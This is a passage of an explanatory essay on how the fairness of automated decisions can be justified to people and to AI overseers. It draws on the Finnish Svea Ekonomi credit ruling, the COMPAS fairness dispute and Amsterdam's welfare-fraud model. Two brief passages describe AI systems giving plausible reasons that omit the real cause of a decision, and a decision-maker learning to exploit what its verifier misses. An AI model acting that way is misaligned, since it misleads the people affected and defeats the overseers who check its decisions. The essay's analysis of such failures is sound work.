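# How an AI system could convince a human or another AI that its decision is fair

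## What it means to justify an automated decision to someone else

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes while mostly following the software's output. Banks use such decisions to grant credit, employers to choose applicants to interview, welfare offices to check claims, and courts to help set bail or parole. Because these decisions distribute benefits and burdens, people ask whether they are fair. The answer may come from the company or agency in charge, or from the AI system itself, which can now produce reasons for its output on request. Showing another party that a system is fair is a separate problem from building a fair one, and a refused loan in Finland illustrates most of the difficulties.

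In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he asked the company to justify the refusal. Svea first replied that it was not obliged to, then that it had relied on a credit rating that a scoring service had produced by statistical methods. The company agreed that such ratings could differ considerably from an applicant's real situation and might seem unfair to him.

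Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman spent more than a year on the case. The man had no payment defaults on record, so the system had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and nobody asked what he earned. The system gave each group points based on how common bad credit records were in it. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

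### Explanation and justification

The ombudsman found an explanation, an account of how the system reached its decision. As far as anyone can tell, the explanation was faithful, meaning that it named the factors that actually affected the decision. The man had instead asked for a justification, which is a case that the decision was right or permissible under a stated standard. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes the same distinction and reserves the term "justifying explanation" for an account that both explains and justifies a decision.

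Svea eventually offered a justification to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, arguing that different treatment is not discrimination if it rests on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. According to Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, the tribunal accepted the aim, since lenders run a business and the law itself provides for creditworthiness checks, but rejected the means. It held that assessing creditworthiness consists of looking at an individual's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not rely solely on the statistical behaviour of other people.

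The tribunal then considered each variable. EU law already bars gender as an actuarial factor in financial services. Scoring applicants by mother tongue amounted in practice to sorting them by ethnicity. Svea had not shown that an applicant's address is evidence of their ability to repay. The tribunal partly accepted only the use of age, which might have some relevance for young applicants. In 2018 it prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order. Svea did not appeal.

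So a perfectly faithful explanation can belong to an unfair decision. In this case the faithful explanation is what sank it.

A fair decision can also come with a false explanation. Suppose the man applies to another lender, which checks his income and debts and refuses him because the repayments would exceed what he has left each month. That decision looks defensible by the tribunal's criteria. But the lender drafts its refusal letters with an explanation tool, and the letter gives his short time in his current job as the reason, though it played no part. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) describes how a popular kind of tool builds a simple model around the complicated one and explains the simple model, and he warns that such explanations are not always faithful to the original. Language models can also state reasons that omit the real cause. Misled by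 the letter, the man may stay in his job for a year and be refused again.

Górski leans towards judging a decision by its justification, even when the explanation of how it was made is false. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired as she decided. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski applies the same rule to a bank that relies on a credit score. In *Reasonable Machines*, Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) go further. Humans often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards, and society tolerates this as long as the reasons meet its moral and legal standards. On their view, an opaque AI system likewise needs no transparency if a separate component can produce acceptable reasons for what it did.

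This view is partly right, but it fails in the case of the Finnish loan. A component that searched the man's file for an acceptable reason would easily have found that the lender had no verified income for him. That is true, and a cautious lender might well refuse him for it. But Svea would have lent to a woman with the same file, and missing income data can't justify refusing him while accepting her. To notice this, someone has to know what actually caused the decision or compare the two cases. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also warns that a company can deliberately give rational-looking grounds for an otherwise unjustifiable decision to nudge people out of contesting it.

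### Who has to be convinced

A loan applicant can catch a wrong income figure in his own file, but he cannot tell whether the lender applies its stated reason to everybody, because he cannot see other people's files. Some people cannot check even their own case. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, retells the story of a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820 whom Bank of America refused a card, partly because of a second score from a company called SageStream. He asked SageStream how it had calculated the score and got no satisfactory answer.

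Leben thinks people in this position should want explanations as evidence of fairness, and that the useful kind is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. It is "positive" evidence of fairness if some change within the applicant's control, such as paying off part of a debt, would have brought approval. It is "negative" evidence of fairness if a change in a protected attribute (a trait such as race, sex or religion on which the law or ethics forbids basing the decision) would not have brought approval. The Finnish loan decision fails the negative check on both gender and language. It also does badly on the positive check, because almost the only thing in the score that the man could have changed was his address. Leben's scheme depends on a theory of fairness that allows people to be treated differently only for things plausibly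 under their control. A lender who thinks any predictive trait is acceptable to use will not accept the scheme.

A human overseer (the loan officer, auditor, ombudsman or judge who must accept, reject or correct the decision) can often demand more explanation than the applicant can. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists the questions an explanation might answer: what the main factors were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Svea gave the applicant a vague answer to the first question and no answer to the others, but gave the ombudsman answers to all of them. A loan officer with a score on the screen and a queue of applicants, however, is hardly better placed than the applicant. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) points out that the officer still has to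 justify the final decision to other people.

The overseer can also be another AI, which can run far more checks than a person. With black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and see outputs but not inspect the model or its data, it could resubmit the Finnish application thousands of times with the gender, language and address switched. With fuller access, it could work through the whole record of the computation. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) counts that record as the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision, though no loan applicant could read it. But an AI overseer may have learned the same prejudices from similar data. The survey also models a more troubling case, in which the decision-maker's reward depends on the verifier's verdict. If training rewards a system whenever the verifier approves, the system will tend to learn to exploit whatever the verifier misses.

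### Fair by which standard

A fairness standard is a rule people use to judge whether a decision, or a set of decisions, is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes fairness as a contested notion, and there are many formulas for it. Most of the relevant ones fall into three groups.

Group fairness compares statistics across groups. Statistical parity requires the same average prediction for men as for women. Equal error rates require the lender to wrongly refuse the same share of the people in each group who would have repaid. Other standards require a given score to mean the same thing in every group. When groups differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome being predicted, these standards conflict, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score famously showed. Svea's scoring failed statistical parity. But the encyclopedia also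 describes the philosopher Eva's standard of base rate tracking, which requires average risk scores to mirror the real rates in each group, and Svea's method did something close to that by design. A lender free to choose its own group standard could therefore have presented the same system as fair.

Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly, so it depends on which similarities count. Svea could have said that a man and a woman with identical files are not similar, because women default less often, but the tribunal in effect answered that only a person's own finances count. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that under structural injustice, algorithms on their own lack a sufficiently nuanced model of which cases are relevantly alike. Researchers also disagree about whether individual fairness conflicts with group fairness. Leben thinks it does whenever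 one group has more of the qualifying traits than another, for instance more wealth as a result of past injustice. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict rests on a misconception. The Finnish loan case doesn't settle this disagreement, because the scoring did poorly on both individual and group fairness.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision-maker reaches a decision, while distributive fairness concerns who ends up with what. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) applies this distinction to machine learning. Svea never looked at the man's income and at first refused to give reasons. A proper check might have shown that he could not afford the loan. Denying it would then have been the right outcome, but he could still have complained about the process. Applicants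 are also best placed to make this kind of complaint, because it doesn't require anyone else's data.

### Evidence and persuasion

Svea truthfully stated that it had based the refusal on a statistical credit rating. A scrupulous lender with a statistical model would have written the same thing, so the statement was weak evidence that the decision was fair. An argument is evidence of fairness only to the extent that an unfair system could not have offered it equally well.

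Probability theory makes this exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the system is fair than if it is unfair. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

odds of fairness after = odds of fairness before × P(evidence | fair) / P(evidence | unfair)

Suppose an overseer is 70% confident that a system is fair, which means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The system gives a sensible-sounding explanation of a kind that 95% of fair systems and 90% of unfair ones could give. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise to about 2.46 and the probability of fairness to about 71%. If the system instead passes a test that 95% of fair systems but only 20% of unfair ones pass, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, so the odds rise to about 11.1 and the probability to about 92%.

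Counting systems gives the same result. Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems are fair and 300 are unfair. If 665 of the fair systems and 270 of the unfair ones give the explanation, then 71% of the systems that give it are fair (665 of 935). The same 665 fair systems pass the test, but only 60 unfair ones do, so 92% of the systems that pass are fair (665 of 725). Of the systems that fail, about 13% are fair (35 of 275).

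Adding more explanations does not help much. Ten explanations, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the overseer's confidence to about 80% if they were independent, but they aren't, because a system that can write one acceptable letter can write ten. These percentages are assumed. In practice, nobody knows what share of unfair systems would pass, and that share probably rises gradually once developers learn what the test is.

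Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a single explanation from a remote system cannot rule out discrimination. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but gives each of them another reason they are likely to accept. The classic way to catch him is to send several people to the door who differ only in skin colour. For the Finnish loan, that would mean applying again as a woman. But if Svea had admitted at the outset that being a man counted against the applicant, its explanation would have been close to decisive evidence of discrimination, because a lender that ignores gender has no reason to say so.

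*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews research in which explanations raised perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a decision is, not how fair it is by a stated standard. The explanations also narrowed the gap people perceive between automated and human deciders. Some of this change may be warranted. But if an explanation with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 takes people from 70% confidence to 90%, nearly all of the increase is due to persuasion, because the evidence only justifies a rise to about 71%.

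An explanation can mislead people even if it is true. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object that counterfactual explanations risk misleading the public about the normative features of a model. A lender whose model weighs both income and gender can truthfully tell a rejected man that he would have got the loan if he earned another €200 a month, without telling him that he would also have got it if he were a woman.

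### Judging the decision, the account and the standard

The calculation above took the meaning of "fair" for granted, but an overseer can't. Besides the first-order question of whether the refusal was fair, the overseer faces a second-order question of whether to believe someone's case that it was. Answering that second question requires judging the decision, the account given of it, and the standard used to assess both.

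In Finland, different people fought over the decision, the account of it and the standard behind it. The tribunal judged the decision. The account went to the Data Protection Ombudsman, a separate authority. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) records that Svea's notices did not specify the logic of its processing well enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision, and that the ombudsman ordered the company to change them. Svea contested the standard. After the tribunal's ruling, Svea's country manager said, according to AlgorithmWatch, that no outside body should be able to define credit criteria.

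The standard is the easiest of these to overlook, because a company can honestly meet and carefully document a standard that it chose for convenience. In *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) therefore call on developers to explain to users which definition of fairness they implemented and why they thought it the best one for the case. They suggest publishing the choice as a path through a decision tree, with a reason at each fork. That would at least make the choice public, though a company could still write persuasive reasons for a standard it chose for convenience. Many philosophers would also ask for reasons that the people affected could themselves accept, which is the issue in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model.

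The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness*, published in April 2026, found that some credit institutions had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models comply with equality and discrimination law. Under amendments due to take effect in November 2026, lenders must as a rule give refused applicants the grounds in writing if they ask. The man who was refused credit for building materials could have obtained such a letter, but he would still have needed someone to compare it with a woman's to see whether the lender had treated them differently.

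## COMPAS: two fairness standards that cannot both be met

The Finnish borrower needed somebody to compare his case with a woman's. In 2016 journalists made a similar comparison for thousands of American defendants scored by the COMPAS software, but it didn't settle whether the software was fair.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that started the dispute, COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, derives the scores from 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

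### What each side measured

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court records and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. For 7,214 people they had a full two years of records. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide treats both as a reason for closer supervision. The results for Black and white defendants were:

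| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend, then compared error rates by race. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who were labelled higher-risk, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders who were labelled low-risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The tool's mistakes therefore tended to disadvantage Black defendants and favour white ones.

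Northpointe compared the positive predictive value (PPV) for each group, which is the share of people labelled higher risk who did reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Calibration applies the same idea to every score, so among people with a score of 7, for example, the same share should reoffend in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race in the Broward data. Northpointe argued that the gap in error rates was a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups with different distributions of risk. It also dismissed ProPublica's error rates as useless to practitioners. This objection has some merit, since a judge at a bail hearing can see the score but not who will reoffend.

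ProPublica replied that the figures look different to a defendant. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly holds that both sides were right, because they were measuring different things.

ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, which made the overall two-year recidivism rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This distorts the PPV figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

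### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that this pattern follows from arithmetic whenever the groups' base rates differ, so Northpointe didn't have to do anything unusual to produce it.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of these as higher risk. If the PPV is, say, 0.6, then these correct labels make up 60% of all higher-risk labels, and there are 0.4/0.6 false ones for each correct one. In general, the number of false positives is the number of correct labels times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

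FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with a base rate of 0.3. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 350 of them higher-risk. A PPV of 0.6 means those 350 are 60% of everyone with the label, so about 233 people who don't reoffend also get it, which is 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the other group, 300 people reoffend and the tool labels 210 of them higher-risk, along with 140 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or 20%. The tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its higher-risk label is equally reliable, but a person who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get that label in the group with the higher base rate.

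In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates, but only by accepting a much higher false negative rate for Black defendants or giving up equal PPV. Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV for Black defendants matched the 59% for white defendants, equalising the false positive rates would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%, so the tool would miss most Black reoffenders. If Black defendants instead had the same error rates as white defendants, about 70% of Black defendants labelled higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 59% of white defendants with the same label. Chouldechova thinks this kind of solution may be preferable in at least some cases. One way to achieve it is to set a different cutoff for each group.

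Chouldechova's identity concerns a label at one cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a score has to match the real frequency, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
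- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect.

A short calculation shows why the two standards conflict. Suppose that in both groups the average score is x for people who reoffend and y for people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. With a base rate of 0.5, this simplifies to 1 − x = y. With a base rate of 0.3, it becomes 3(1 − x) = 7y. Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, so the score must predict perfectly, giving every reoffender 1 and everybody else 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and even a useless score that gives everyone the base rate satisfies them.

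Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, so it would still apply if a human judge estimated risk instead of COMPAS.

Later work has ruled out other combinations of standards. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reviews results showing that any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict, and its own analysis covers every finite checklist of fairness criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that when base rates differ, only selecting people at random achieves both statistical parity and equal error rates.

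### The case for each standard

If the standards can't all hold, perhaps one of them is the right one. The argument for calibration is that a judge needs to know what a score means. Suppose a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for men and a 48% risk for women. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. A judge who didn't know might detain women who were less dangerous than men she released.

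In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. So the county's use of COMPAS on women fails the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS on race.

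Beyond calibration, Corbett-Davies and Goel want courts to use the most accurate risk estimates available and a single threshold for everybody, so that equally risky people are treated equally. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to compare rules that each detain 30% of defendants. The rules that met common definitions of fairness between groups detained some low-risk people and led to more violent crime by released defendants than the rule that considered only public safety.

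The argument for equal error rates is based on the harm that errors do to the people misjudged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to anyone labelled high risk. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added ten months, Black defendants in Broward who didn't reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who didn't. Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

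How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help with avoiding another offence, and a false positive there may benefit the person. In a bail hearing, it can lead to someone being jailed. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that each standard serves a particular party's interests. It also notes that the whole debate focused on the tool and neglected how courts use it. ProPublica's 805 false positives are a count of labels rather than detentions, and some of those defendants may have gone home the same day.

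Calibration seems to be the minimum for any score a judge will read, because an uncalibrated score misleads her. But it is weak evidence of fairness. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) notes that machine learning models typically satisfy this kind of standard by default, which means that many unfair models will too. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how someone could even use a calibrated score to discriminate on purpose. A bank that wants to refuse minority applicants could score people only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. As long as minority and majority residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated, and the bank can use it to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Svea's use of addresses seems similar.

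### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main objection to equal error rates is the problem of infra-marginality. A decision-maker discriminates by applying different thresholds to different groups, which affects people near the threshold (the margin). But an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the same threshold applies to everyone.

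Suppose a court knows each person's true risk and labels anyone above 50% as high risk, whatever their group. Group A has 60 people with a 70% risk and 40 with a 20% risk. Group B has 20 people with a 70% risk and 80 with a 20% risk. In group A, 50 people don't reoffend, and 18 of them were labelled high risk, so the false positive rate is 36%. In group B, 70 people don't reoffend, and 6 of them were labelled high risk, so the rate is about 9%. To raise group B's rate to 36%, the court would have to label 24 of its people with a 20% risk as high risk, which wouldn't help anyone in group A.

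This is a good argument against treating a gap in error rates as proof of discrimination. When base rates differ, a fair tool will usually produce a gap too, so the gap is weak evidence of discrimination, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1. But the objection also applies to Northpointe's comparison of PPVs. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed it against tests that compare how often decisions turn out well, such as how often borrowers in each group repay. Comparing PPVs is a test of this type, so Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both sides' statistics.

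The example also assumes that the court knows the true risks, which nobody knew in Broward. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, COMPAS ranked them correctly about 64% of the time by ProPublica's calculation, and Northpointe describes 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. With a tool this inaccurate, some of the gap could come from information the tool lacks about one group, and nobody can tell from the error rates alone whether it comes from that or from a real difference in risk.

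In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary people see unequal results as fair when groups differ. They asked people to rate hypothetical systems that predict cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of the 28 questions gave a different combination of two facts: how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone, and how much training data there was for each race. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems on a seven-point scale. One was 88% accurate for both races, another was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

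When the separate models were equally accurate, or when the question gave no accuracies, participants preferred systems that performed equally well for both races. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead was statistically significant over the system that averaged the two accuracies, but less certain over the system that raised both races to the higher level. Participants also seemed to care about what caused the difference. If the race with more training data had the better results, the three systems' ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because people attributed the gap to uneven data collection.

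Tong and colleagues read this as support for infra-marginality, but the evidence is thin. The participants were hardly lay people. The researchers recruited them through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 people in the final sample rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. Another 295 people started the survey but didn't finish it or failed the quality checks. The questions also gave accuracies but not base rates, because the researchers feared that base rates would confuse people.

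Oddly, people rated a system that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B as fairer than one that was 88% accurate for both, although the second is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The researchers suggest that participants anchored on the original accuracies. Participants may also have found the better system implausible. Either way, perceived fairness depended on which numbers people saw first, and a company that controls the presentation can choose those numbers.

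### Arrests are not crimes

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute counted arrests, but the courts care about crimes. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 50% in another. The records will show base rates of 40% and 25%. A score that predicts arrests will rate the heavily policed group as riskier, and it will pass a calibration test because the test uses the same arrest records. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may also have committed crimes that nobody solved.

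The problem could be large. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested and convicted at different rates, especially for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less prone to this bias. That would not have easily solved the problem for COMPAS, which had a separate score for violent crime. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people this score predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so, and that it misclassified Black defendants as higher risk twice as often as white defendants.

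This objection undermines both standards. If policing created part of the difference in base rates, part of the conflict between the standards is an artefact of the data, but nobody can tell from arrest records how large that part is.

### A secret score in court

A defendant has only his own score, not the thousands of outcomes that ProPublica could compare. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerns a man whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS bar charts that showed him at high risk on all three scales. The report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, but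 the prosecutor cited the scores at sentencing. The judge told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community, ruled out probation, and imposed terms totaling eleven years, six of them in initial confinement.

Loomis argued that using a score whose method was secret violated his right to due process. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including twelve arrests, so he could check the answers and could have corrected a wrong one. But Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret, so he could not check how much each answer counted or how the answers became a score. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The EU's top court later faced a similar claim of secrecy in a case about Dun and Bradstreet Austria.

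Loomis and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used his gender. Loomis thought it counted being a man as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared him with other men. Because Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study, Loomis could not find out whether the scores were calibrated for defendants there, or how often they were wrong about them.

The court ruled against him unanimously. It accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, the sort of argument that failed in Finland, although Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. It also allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community, and they have to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every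 sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has kept the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool uses a national comparison sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

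The trial judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, which seems to have reassured the court. His claim may well be true, given Loomis's record, but a judge swayed by the score could have sincerely said the same thing.

The warnings have a similar weakness. They are the same in every report, so they can't help a judge tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. They give her a reason to trust all the scores less but don't indicate how much less. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject, and the justices then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and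 weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

### What a system may truthfully claim

Northpointe could truthfully say that the higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants in Broward County, but not that COMPAS was fair by every reasonable standard. No maker of an imperfect risk score can say that when base rates differ between groups. Someone who says only that a system "is fair" therefore leaves out what an overseer most needs to know, which is the standard being used.

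To make a more honest claim, Northpointe would give the results by both standards. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. Northpointe would also name the county and the years, give the base rates, and say "new arrest" where the data are about arrests. Ruf and Detyniecki want developers to publish their reasons for choosing a fairness standard, including an assessment of how good the outcome data are. Their example is a rapid Covid test, whose results developers can check against a more accurate laboratory test. Northpointe would have to say that it has no more accurate measure of crime to check COMPAS against.

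An overseer can also use the impossibility results to catch a false claim. If a vendor reports base rates of 50% and 30% and says that its tool has a PPV of 60%, a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the overseer can tell without seeing the model that at least one of the figures is wrong. The check catches only careless or dishonest arithmetic, since an unfair system can have consistent figures. It also doesn't justify choosing one standard over another, which Amsterdam had to do for its welfare fraud model.

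## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and justification to those affected

Amsterdam's welfare department did much of what critics had wanted from Northpointe. It picked a fairness standard, gave reasons for it, tested its model before using it on anyone, and let outsiders examine the results. The model, Smart Check, selected welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, traces the project back to 2019.

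Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, the city's model, was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. The city projected that this would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million each year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To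 Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

### The model and its standard

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic (and sometimes from pairs of them), so anyone who has the model can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised or lowered her score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

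The city told the public that this involved no automated decision-making. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. But an investigation is itself a burden, and if the first employee mostly followed the model, the choice of whom to investigate was an automated decision.

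The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. "Investigation-worthy" cases were also overrepresented in the sample. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that they made up more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits.

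As its standard, the city chose an equal false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by everyone in the group. Its reason was that a needless investigation does harm, and groups should bear that harm equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus Northpointe's PPV), because it thought that this measured the efficiency of the predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated these and other measures for the original model:

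| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's standard) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the last measure, and non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the other three, but by very different amounts. Non-Dutch applicants' false positive share was 29% higher than Dutch applicants', while their false positive rate was 70% higher.

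The two measures differ because the false positive share also depends on how many people in the group have nothing to investigate. The figures imply that about 530 in every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 in every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The model wrongly flagged 137 of those 530 and 177 of those 403. If a group has few such people, its false positive share can be low even if the model wrongly flags a large fraction of them.

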